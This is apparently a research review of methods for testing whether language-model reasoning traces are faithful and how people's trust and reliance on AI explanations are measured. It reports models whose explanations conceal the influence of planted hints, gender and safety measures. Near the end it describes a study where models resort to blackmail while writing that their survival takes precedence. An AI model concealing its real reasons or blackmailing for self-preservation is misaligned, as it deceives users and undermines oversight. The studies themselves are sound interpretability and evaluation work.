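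A trace can also pass this test without being a good explanation. Suppose the professor hint leads a model to write a one-sided argument for option C, and the argument then leads it to answer C. Replacing the argument with dots may well change the answer, in which case the trace counts as faithful. Yet the trace never mentions the professor's hint, which is why the model argued for C.

### Comparing influential concepts with mentioned ones

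Tests with planted hints don't show whether explanations mention the influences already present in ordinary questions. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) look for these influences by changing one concept at a time, such as a person's age or gender. They asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse, with a short description of each candidate's skills and character. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the genders and left everything else the same, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited age, character and skills, but never gender.

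The method turns this comparison into a score in three steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in each question and rewrites the question with a different value for each one. The effect of a concept is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the answers to the rewritten and original questions.
2. The second model also reads the explanations and records how often each concept appears as a reason.
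3. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the effects and the rates of mention. It is high if explanations often mention concepts with large effects and rarely mention concepts with small ones.

For the nurse question, the effect of swapping genders is 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74), or about 0.42. The effect would be 0 if gender had made no difference. The explanations never mention gender, so it lowers the correlation.

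The method's main attraction is that it identifies what explanations leave out. Matton and colleagues applied it to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to expose social bias, the explanations concealed the influence of some social biases, as earlier work had found, and of safety measures, which was a new finding. On medical questions, the explanations made misleading claims about which evidence had influenced the answers. A low overall score would not show a designer that a model's explanations conceal the influence of gender, but a designer who knows this can avoid using the model to compare men and women.

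The results depend on the second model, which has to make clean edits and recognise reasons however they are worded. A single question also contains too few concepts for a stable correlation, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information between similar questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that changing one concept at a time misses effects that appear only when two change together. When they applied the method to breast cancer records, it also produced medically inconsistent patients.

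### Predicting the model's other answers

An explanation that reveals how a model decides should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. Mayne and colleagues measure this property, called simulatability. The simulatability gain is how much the reader's predictions improve over those made without the explanation.

The cases came from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model first judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second language model, the predictor, then sees another patient from the dataset who differs in at most two features, and predicts the first model's answer for that patient. It predicts once after seeing only the original question and answer, and again after also reading the explanation. Using real records as the changed inputs avoids the impossible patients that automatic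 edits can create.

Suppose a predictor makes 1,000 predictions and gets 700 right without explanations and 800 right with them. The gain is 10 percentage points. Only 300 predictions could have improved, so Mayne and colleagues also divide the gain by that share:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In this example, the result is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. This net figure can hide harm, since the explanations may have corrected 130 wrong predictions and made 30 correct ones wrong.

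Explanations helped for all 18 models tested, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11.0% to 36.5% after normalisation. The normalised gain also varied by subject, from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For one Qwen model, even a predictor that always knew the most likely answer would have reached only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the model's explanations.

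Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. This happened with about 5–15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it made the car swerve into the men.

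A gain could also arise because any sensible explanation helps, whoever wrote it. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave normalised gains of 30.2–35.9%, and the replacements gave 28.0–33.2%. The models' own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7–4.3 percentage points. *From Plausible to Actionable* doubts that models can report on their own processing, because the same process generates answers and explanations without any record of how an answer came about. The advantage is modest evidence that they can, but about nine-tenths of the gain was available from a model that had no access to the first model's processing. Either different models decide on similar grounds, or generic good reasons are enough to improve predictions.

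The choice of changed questions can also distort this test. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, in which a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain its answer that the hummingbird is heavier. Readers can't predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill unless they know what weight it would give for the bill, which the explanation could not be expected to mention.

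*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) takes its cases from real conversations with chatbots. An investigating model looks for unexpected behaviour and runs 5–15 experiments to find its cause. In one conversation, the model Gemma misstated the range of numbers a short program could return. It did so in 26 of 30 attempts when the program's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". A good explanation of the mistake should therefore let a reader predict that renaming the parameters will fix it.

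Karvonen and colleagues used such cases to test three tools that interpret a model's internal activity. None of the tools helped another model predict the effects of edits better than it could from the conversation alone. The team also warns that success with planted hints may not generalise. For example, a training method by Hase and Potts improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 points on more ordinary questions.

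Better models may also stop following hints, which would leave little to measure. Mayne and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer predictions. However, the open models in Young's study switched to the hinted answer in 20–45% of runs on average, so hint tests still have cases to measure.

### Removing knowledge from the model

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) change the model itself in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. Suppose a model recommends a spa trip to improve health, and its trace includes the claim that rest is good for health. The tester trains a copy of the model to unlearn that claim, then asks the original and the copy to answer without writing a trace. If their answers differ, the original probably used that knowledge.

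A strict score counts a trace as faithful if unlearning any single step changes the answer. A graded score measures how much unlearning each step lowers the probability of the original answer. Sun and colleagues add a third score, the share of steps that change the answer when unlearned. If only one step in a four-step trace changes the answer, the trace is faithful by the strict score but gets 0.25 on theirs.

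Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons why unlearning might not change the model's answer: the procedure failed to remove the knowledge, the model had several valid routes to the answer, or the trace is unfaithful. The test cannot distinguish between these. It also covers only knowledge that appears in the trace, so it cannot detect the influence of a professor the trace doesn't mention. Sun and colleagues note that the test works poorly for arithmetic and code, because weakening the model's knowledge of a number or a plus sign may disrupt unrelated calculations.

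### Why the tests disagree

If a model receives a professor's hint that the answer is option C, and its trace gives an argument for C without mentioning the professor, the trace fails the hint test. It may pass the filler test because the model needed the argument, and the unlearning test because the argument drew on knowledge the model used. It may also help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions with the same hint, but not its answers without the hint. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The hint test measures whether the explanation is complete, editing the trace measures whether the model uses the text, unlearning measures whether the model uses the knowledge expressed in the text, and simulatability measures whether the text helps a reader predict the model's behaviour.

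Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found many such cases. They gave three small models, with 3–8 billion parameters, hints from a professor, from hidden data in the prompt, or from black squares that marked an option. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces behind hint-driven answers did not mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava then applied other tests to the traces that omitted it. When Llama-3.2-3B was given black squares, 60% of these traces passed the filler test. For every hint and task, at least half of the same model's traces that the unlearning test could assess passed that test.

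They conclude that hint tests wrongly count explanations as unfaithful when they are only incomplete, as every explanation is. To support this, they generated many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. For the professor hint, this chance was close to 90% across 16 traces with Gemma, but stayed below 50% with the two Llama models. For the other two hints, extra traces made little difference.

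The Gemma result is weaker than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint in only 15% of its traces has a 93% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The experiment shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but someone who reads one trace will usually not see such a mention. If the professor changed the answer, leaving that out is a serious omission for a reader deciding whether to accept the answer, even if every other sentence is accurate.

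Barez and colleagues agree that a trace need not report every internal step. They require it to disclose the critical causes and to contain steps that affect the answer. They also ask for soundness, meaning that the reasoning follows the proper rules, but concede that this cannot be strict because a model may reason badly. Soundness is better treated as part of correctness, because a faithful trace of bad reasoning should show the flaws. If soundness is set aside, the two sides differ mainly about whether an influential hint is a critical cause. A hint clearly is one when removing it would change the answer, and hint tests count only those cases.

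### Testing the tests

If these tests all measured the same property, training a model to do well on one should improve its results on the others. Sun and colleagues tried this with three models of 4–8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions. They distinguish contextual faithfulness, measured by changing or comparing text, from parametric faithfulness, measured by changing the model's stored knowledge. For each question, they sampled several traces and trained the model to prefer the one that scored best on a chosen test.

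Training on a contextual test improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the unlearning test improved contextual scores in 47 of 55 (85%). Sun and colleagues consider the unlearning test a better training target because its benefits were more consistent, although these success rates are almost equal. The clearest support for their view is that training on the unlearning test improved early answering and filler scores in every case. The improvements in both directions show that the two approaches have something in common, but they were small, averaging 0.013 or 0.020, depending on the training method, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1.

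The contextual tests agreed less well with one another. Training on one of the four edits improved the score on another in only 96 of 144 cases, compared with about half expected by chance. After training on added mistakes, paraphrasing scores got worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model that is very sensitive to changes in its trace tends to do well on added mistakes but may also react to harmless changes of wording. Reporting one of these scores as "faithfulness" is therefore misleading.

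Even if faithfulness tests agreed, they could all be wrong. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava check the tests on cases where they know which explanation is faithful. They alter one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital, usually by writing the false fact into the prompt. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first copy but not to the second. A good test, applied to the first copy, should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London one. Random guessing would succeed half the time.

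None of the seven tests beat chance on all four tasks with both models. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, doing significantly better than chance in 5 of 8 comparisons. On the fact-checking task, the filler test identified the faithful explanation 82.4% of the time with Qwen but only 28.0% of the time with Gemma.

Some of the low scores overstate how badly the tests performed. The word-insertion test scored 0% throughout, and simulatability never exceeded 7.7%, but both give coarse scores, so the two explanations often tie, and a tie counts as a failure. This version of simulatability also predicts the answer to the original question, so its result is weak evidence about the method of Mayne and colleagues, which predicts answers to different questions. On a task about analogies between cities and countries, the alterations may have failed, because the models usually assigned the supposedly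 faithful explanation a lower probability than the other. The fact-checking task does not have this problem, but only two tests scored above 50% on it with both models, and neither exceeded 60%. One was paraphrasing, and the other compares the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the trace.

### Choosing explanations for a user study

Testing whether faithfulness affects trust requires explanations that differ in faithfulness and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Comparing two models with different average faithfulness scores does not isolate faithfulness. Suppose one model mentions the hints that influenced its answers 70% of the time and another does so 40% of the time. The first model's explanations cannot all be treated as faithful, because 30% of its hint-driven answers still omit the hint. The two models also differ in accuracy and style.

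Planted hints let a study designer label individual explanations. The designer can take a question on which the hint changed the answer, then show one group an explanation that mentions the hint and another group one that does not. The explanation that leaves out the hint omits a cause of the answer, but the one that mentions it may still be unfaithful in other respects. Mentioning the hint may also make the answer look less credible, so the designer should measure plausibility separately. For this reason, Sun treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether an explanation helps users achieve their goal) as separate qualities.

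For behaviour that nobody planted, the designer can edit the prompt for each item and test how the model responds, as Karvonen and colleagues do. A complete investigation costs about $1–2 in usage fees. The experiments show which changes alter the model's behaviour, but the investigator's written account of the cause may be partly wrong, so it needs further checks before it serves as the faithful explanation.

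Researchers should test the same text that participants will read. Young's results rule out using a trace's faithfulness score to describe the final answer, and a summary of the trace would need its own test. The answer and the explanation should also come from the same run, because *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that asking a model to explain itself can change its decisions.

The test should match the claim the study is meant to support. A hint test suits a study of whether people accept answers with a concealed cause, while trace edits suit a study of whether people can identify the steps that affected the answer. Simulatability comes closest to measuring what users learn about a model, but Mayne and colleagues used language models as predictors, and people may learn less from the same explanation, or something different.

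Poor tests also make null results hard to interpret. If a study finds that people trust explanations with high and low filler scores equally, people may be insensitive to faithfulness, or the scores may have sorted the explanations little better than chance. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by using items where the cause of the model's answer is known.

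## Measuring trust and reliance

Researchers can test whether faithful explanations change trust by asking people how much they trust a system or by recording what people do with its answers. The two methods often give different results, and whether an explanation appears to help can depend on the formula researchers use.

### Questionnaires

The simplest self-report measure is a single trust rating after each answer, which Palod and colleagues used. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) instead waited until the end and had participants rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", from 1 to 7.

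Körber's *Trust in Automation* questionnaire, published in 2019, has 19 statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A rating of 4 for "The system works reliably" scores 4 points, but a 4 for "The system reacts unpredictably" scores 2, because agreeing with it indicates distrust. The researcher then averages the points for related statements.

Only two of the 19 statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system", are directly about trust in the system at hand. The other 17 cover its competence and predictability, the developers' intentions, the person's experience with similar systems and their attitude to automation in general. An average over all 19 would be hard to interpret in a study of explanations, because almost any explanation, faithful or not, could raise agreement with "I was able to understand why things happened", while no explanation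 should affect "I have already used similar systems".

Expert reviewers in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) judged that Körber's questionnaire met 8 of 13 criteria for sound development. Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions. The reviewers judged that the statements in the final version, none of which cover what the user would risk, do not capture this definition.

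Questionnaires about the whole system can also miss differences that ratings of single answers detect. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, had 418 people rate 15 AI assessments of skin images. Participants saw one of five sets of images, and the AI performed better on some sets than on others. Which set they saw explained 6.4% of the variance in trust ratings for single assessments, but only 0.2% of the variance in a 30-item questionnaire at the end. However, participants rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, and these ratings correlated at 0.87 to 0.93. A question about trust in a single prediction may therefore measure little more than a guess about its accuracy, at least for images.

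### Counting accepted answers

If researchers know which answers are right, they can calculate four measures of reliance from the same counts:

- acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted / all right answers
- acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers
- false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted
- accuracy of judgement = (right answers accepted + wrong answers rejected) / all answers

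Suppose a chatbot gives 50 right and 50 wrong answers. The table shows what a user accepts without explanations, with explanations, and with text that makes the user a fifth more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Accuracy of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 45% | 55% |
| Explanation | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 43% | 60% |
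| Purely persuasive text | 36 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 45% | 56% |

With explanations, the user accepts five more wrong answers, yet false trust falls from 45% to 43% because the total number of accepted answers grows proportionally more, from 55 to 70. Palod and colleagues' results, covered in a later section, include a case where false trust falls while wrong acceptances rise. Purely persuasive text also leads the user to accept five more wrong answers, but false trust does not change.

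With the explanations in the second row, the user wrongly rejects ten fewer answers but wrongly accepts five more. This leaves the user worse off if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might with a question about drug doses. Readers can make this calculation if a study reports both acceptance rates.

Palod and colleagues point out that a user can also achieve very low false trust by rejecting nearly everything. False trust also depends heavily on how often the system is right. If the user in the first row kept the same habits with a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, they would accept 54 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and false trust would be 8%. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers in their study wrong so that errors would be common enough to study. Their false-trust figures are useful for comparing explanations, but they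 don't estimate how often users of a real product are misled.

Accuracy of judgement is misleading in a different way when the system is mostly right. Suppose it gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and an explanation raises the acceptance rate for both by 10 percentage points. The user accepts eight more right answers and two more wrong ones, so accuracy rises by 6 points although the user is no better at telling them apart. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar gain. Written explanations raised its appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 or 3.8 points, depending on how the AI presented its advice. But the study found no significant difference between their effects on right and wrong advice, and it warns against reading the gain as an improved ability to tell right advice from wrong.

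### Switching to the system's answer

A person who gives the same wrong answer as the system may have made the mistake independently rather than relied on the system. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in their guidelines for user studies, in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*. In their experiment on legal contracts, when the person and the model were both wrong, both chose the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time.

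Many studies therefore collect a first answer, show the system's answer, and let the person revise. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures:

- agreement fraction = final answers that match the system's / all answers
- switch fraction = answers changed to match the system's / first answers that differed from the system's

Suppose one moderator at the sports club initially agrees with the classifier on 80 of 100 posts and switches to its answer on 5 of the other 20. Another initially agrees on 50 and switches on 35 of the other 50. Both end with 85% agreement, but the second moderator deferred to the classifier much more often, switching in 70% of disagreements compared with 25% for the first.

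Neither formula takes account of whether the switch was a good idea. Schemmer and colleagues split the disagreements according to who was right:

- relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice
- relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice

Both ratios leave out cases in which the advice confirms the first answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) compares definitions and shows how much this matters. If a person starts with a wrong answer, receives the same answer as advice and keeps it, the traditional definition counts this as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude the case because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect.

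In one experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 16 reviews each person saw, and about half the participants saw LIME highlights with its advice. Highlights raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance changed little, from 71.9% to 69.5%.

Participants without highlights were reluctant to change their minds, and almost equally reluctant whether the AI was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they followed right advice in 29.6% of cases and wrong advice in 28.1%. The second figure follows from the 71.9% of cases in which they kept a right answer, because there were only two possible answers. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the 71.9% as evidence that these participants could often recognise wrong advice, but the similar rates of following right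 and wrong advice suggest otherwise. With highlights, the rates were about 39% for right advice and 31% for wrong advice, which does suggest some ability to tell them apart.

The evidence for that is thin, though. First answers were right only about 55% of the time, so each ratio is calculated from roughly four reviews per person. The ratios also need to be reported together, because a person who never changes an answer scores 100% on self-reliance and 0% on AI reliance.

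Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of reliance. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 8 the agreement fraction, and 8 the switch fraction. Two studies can therefore both report that an explanation improved reliance when they measured different things.

### Checking sources

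Users can also respond to an answer by checking it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims with an AI's verdict on each. For each claim, participants could click to open two evidence documents, then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies that supplied links to outside websites, people clicked only 10–28% of the time. How often people check seems to depend a good deal on how easy checking is, so a low rate doesn't necessarily indicate high trust.

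Measuring how often people check the AI's verdict can still reveal an effect that acceptance rates miss. Written explanations made no significant difference to how often participants used the verdict. But 83% of participants without an explanation opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. Some participants with explanations may have trusted the AI more, and others may have treated the explanation as a summary of the documents. Click counts cannot distinguish these reasons or show whether participants read the documents they opened.

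### Stated trust and behaviour

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, March 2026) compared questionnaires with behaviour directly. In the study, 298 people imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades and background of 15 students and decided whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI made a prediction for each student and was wrong in four cases. Half the participants gave their own answer before seeing the prediction, and about half saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. Everyone then completed a trust questionnaire.

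Trust scores correlated only weakly with agreement (r = 0.25, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.35) and with switching (r = 0.25). Differences in stated trust therefore account for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Spillner and colleagues conclude that stated trust and reliance are distinct and that studies should measure both.

The true relationship may be stronger than 0.25, because an agreement rate based on 15 decisions is a noisy measure, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If all participants had been equally inclined to agree, chance alone could have given their rates a standard deviation of up to 0.114, close to the observed 0.125. The much higher correlation between agreement and switching (r = 0.70) is partly due to how the two are defined, since every switch also counts as an agreement.

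Warren and colleagues found a somewhat stronger link. Stated trust correlated at 0.425 with using the AI's verdict and at −0.29 with how often people reported basing their decision on the evidence. They also report negative correlations between trust and use of the verdict within each of the three groups, which is hard to reconcile with the positive overall figure. Those three correlations average −0.29, the same as the overall figure for evidence, so they may describe use of the evidence instead.

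Users' reliance on AI can also change when their stated trust does not. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlights raised relative AI reliance by 9 points, but average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without highlights and 4.40 with them. Researchers using only the questionnaire would have concluded that highlights had no effect.

### Design choices that change the results

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's, which is the only way to observe whether people change their answer after seeing the AI's. But this procedure can change the behaviour it measures. Spillner and colleagues found that people who answered first were more likely to accept wrong predictions, with odds about 1.6 times as high, although an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found the opposite. The procedure also changed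 the apparent effect of explanations on stated trust. With explanations, average trust was higher among people who answered first (3.34 out of 5, compared with 3.20 without) but lower among those who saw the prediction immediately (3.09, compared with 3.25). Spillner and colleagues recommend evaluating a system in the workflow its users will have.

When participants change their first answer, they may be responding to the AI's prediction rather than to its explanation. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore showed participants the prediction and the model's confidence before the first answer, and added the explanation only afterwards. Any later change must come from the explanation or from the chance to think again. Showing confidence also provides a fair baseline for judging the explanation, because a single percentage is much quicker to read.

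**Rating or ranking.** A person who rates a single explanation has nothing to compare it with, and may give a high score to one that is fluent but false. Ranking several explanations for the same answer makes differences easier to notice. But a ranking does not show whether people trust even the top-ranked explanation, and chatbot users rarely see alternatives side by side. Sharma and colleagues' study, described in a later section, shows that the choice between rating and ranking matters for unfaithful explanations.

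**Payment.** To encourage thought, Palod and colleagues paid $0.25 for each correct judgement, and Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each correct decision. Spillner and colleagues paid a flat fee and acknowledge that the lack of real stakes may have reduced engagement. When a bonus depends on accuracy, accepting a wrong answer loses the user as much money as rejecting a right one. In the example with 100 answers, a user paid $0.25 per correct judgement would earn $13.75 without explanations and $15.00 with them, even though they would accept five more wrong answers with explanations. Ventura and colleagues offered a bonus for estimating the AI's accuracy well, which rewards neither high nor low trust.

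Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues rule out tasks that people can easily solve unaided, such as judging the sentiment of laptop reviews that average 15 words. They recommend tasks that people find laborious or difficult, with a real application and realistic inputs. They say the model should be good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it needs no oversight. For studies of trust, they add that an undesirable outcome must be possible. Of 53 datasets for explanation research, 17 met the criteria for studying reliance, and only four of those also involved more than low risk and passed a quality check.

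Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates questions they mostly could not solve, taken from a competitive Indian engineering entrance exam, so that participants could follow an explanation but seldom verify the answer. This isolates the explanation's influence, but it also keeps the explanation from helping by pointing a knowledgeable reader to evidence they can assess. Schemmer and colleagues' ratios suit such tasks poorly because a person who keeps a correct first answer may have guessed it.

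If study participants must choose an answer, a guess that happens to match the AI's wrong prediction looks like overreliance. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recommend offering "I don't know" as an option, although their participants chose it at most 3.3% of the time.

They also found that many of the model's apparent mistakes were errors in the answer key. One of the researchers reviewed 29 contract questions that the model had apparently got wrong, and changed the official answer to 11 of them after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. The participants' F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 34.9% to 79.4%. The new score may be too high, because this correction could only favour the participants. But the questions a good model gets "wrong" are likely to include errors in the key, and every measure of whether people reject wrong answers depends on those questions.

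## Whether readers can tell that an explanation is unfaithful

Readers can trust faithful explanations more than unfaithful ones only if they notice some difference between them. The most direct test would be to show people explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful and ask which are which. In the closest studies, people instead pick out the steps of a reasoning trace that mattered, rate how faithful an explanation seems, or look for errors planted in the text.

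### Finding the steps that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which steps in a reasoning trace led to which. They gave 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree the same 50 multiple-choice questions, based on traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved 15 school maths problems. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences. Participants had to choose the one whose removal would make the model write a different sentence in place of the target. As a hint, they saw how that different sentence would begin.

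To find the right answers, Levy and colleagues deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept everything else, and had the model write the target again. They turned off random sampling, so any change had to come from the deletion. Another language model rated how similar the old and new targets were in meaning. Ratings of 2 or less out of 10 counted as a change, and ratings of 8 or more as no change. The researchers checked a sample of 200 sentences by hand and found no misjudgements. Each question combined one sentence whose deletion changed the target with three whose deletion did not.

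Participants chose the right sentence 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%. A scientific background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Pooling people's judgements helped a little, with the most popular answer being right for 40% of the questions.

The average combines very different results for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on R1's traces, well above chance, but only 20.9% on Qwen-3's, which is below chance. With Qwen-3, the sentences that looked important were usually the wrong ones. However, only about half of the 50 questions came from each model, so a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap.

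One question in the paper concerns a man called James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target is "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the options are:

- **A:** "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- **B:** a sentence repeating the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** "First, let's understand the components here."

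The right answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the number in the target. Without C, the model starts the target with "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B makes no difference, probably because the problem also gives the length of a sprint. The model may well have taken the number from B when B was there. As with the post that contains both "moron" and "referee", deletion shows what the model needed, which can differ from what it used.

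Some mistakes were easier to avoid. In a problem about counting sheep in three cities, the target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's total. Most participants thought the target depended on an early sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. But the trace repeats that fact immediately before the target, so the early sentence wasn't needed. The right answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", although the trace and the problem both state this elsewhere. Even a reader looking for repetition could not have worked out why deleting one repeated fact mattered and deleting the other did not.

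### Reasoning or accidents of wording

Deleting a sentence could change the next one for trivial reasons. With random sampling turned off, a model always writes the most probable next word, even if another is almost as probable. Suppose it assigns a probability of 51% to starting the next sentence with "Each" and 49% to starting it with "So". Deleting a harmless remark could make "So" more probable, and the model would then write a different sentence. The test would record a dependency even though the remark had barely changed the probabilities. Requiring a large change in meaning doesn't solve this, because the two possible sentences may differ greatly in meaning anyway.

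A question about the price of 16 glasses may be such a case. The trace already contains the right total, $64, when it reaches the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" According to the deletion test, this target depends on the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model states the total instead of questioning it, but the calculation is the same in both versions. Levy and colleagues regenerated only the target, so their results do not show whether a deletion would have changed the final answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, which were easy for them, and many of the deletions may not have affected the answer.

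Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that reasoning models often restate an idea later in the trace after a researcher removes it. In the sprint question, the model could have mentioned the 60 metres one sentence later, and the test would still have recorded a change. They also found that inserting handwritten or borrowed sentences had smaller and less stable effects than inserting sentences the model itself had generated at that point. Artificial edits can therefore miss real influences and record trivial ones.

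Wording that looks trivial to a reader can affect a model's accuracy. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning traces of nine open models on problems that all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, even after the researchers inserted a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. But paraphrasing a trace lowered accuracy, even though it preserved the content. The paraphrases contained fewer expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "let me check", which help models correct themselves.

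*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared final answers across 100 reruns for each sentence and found that the most influential sentences were typically those that plan the work or backtrack on an earlier step. "Let me break this down step by step" is at least a rudimentary plan, so its effect on the sprint trace may not be accidental.

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use an analogy to explain why such sentences are hard to interpret. A person is solving a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory of the work every ten seconds. In each interval, they can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever helped them continue, perhaps in private shorthand, and leave out calculations done in their head. An observer could easily misunderstand the board even though every word on it had a use.

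A fairer test than deleting one sentence would measure how each step affects the final answer over many runs. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with language models as the readers instead of people. The researchers took traces for maths problems that five open models could not reliably solve without writing out steps. They counted a step as important if the model needed it to keep reaching the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which saw the whole trace but only as text, did little better than chance, classifying at most 60% of steps correctly when guessing would get about half. Small classifiers that used the models' internal activity got at least 80%. The researchers had also used internal signals to decide which steps to label as important, which may exaggerate the gap.

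Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, ran the model 50 times from each point in a trace to estimate how much each step changed the probability of its eventual answer. One trace for a geometry problem contains two sentences about possible errors by the model. After the first, which is about the problem setup, the probability of the final answer does not change. After the second, which is about the coordinates of point A, it rises from about 52% to 94%. The wording of the two sentences does not show that the second mattered so much more.

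Du and colleagues asked language models to find the steps that shifted this probability by more than 10 percentage points. Training helped much more with traces that ended in a wrong answer than with those that ended in a right one. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models ranked as most important, 55–60% were influential when the answer was wrong, compared with 8–16% when it was right. Part of the difference may be because wrong answers often appear suddenly in the last step, which is an easy clue.

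Influential steps were rare, making up about 2% of the steps written by the smallest model when it was not in its thinking mode. Traces for easier problems, which included some from GSM8K, were also less likely to contain any. Levy and colleagues used GSM8K too, so it is quite possible that in many of their questions none of the four options affected the model's answer. The 29% measures how well people predict the model's next sentence after a deletion, and is little evidence of how well they would find the steps behind an answer. The results with language models suggest that this second task is also hard, but neither of those two studies tested people on it.

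Readers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a sentence with influence it lacks, which can matter more. Macar and colleagues studied a test scenario in which models resort to blackmail, and reran each trace 100 times from every sentence. Removing statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which appeared in some traces, had almost no effect on whether the models chose blackmail, although a reader would naturally take them as the motive. The models also readily dropped these statements when the researchers resampled them. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

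The questions Levy and colleagues asked did not require participants to recognise an unfaithful trace. A sentence such as "Let me break this down step by step" does not state what caused the next sentence, so a participant who overlooks its influence has not been told anything false. Levy and colleagues describe the ability to see such dependencies as necessary for understanding the model's process through its trace, and their participants mostly lacked that ability, at least for these questions.

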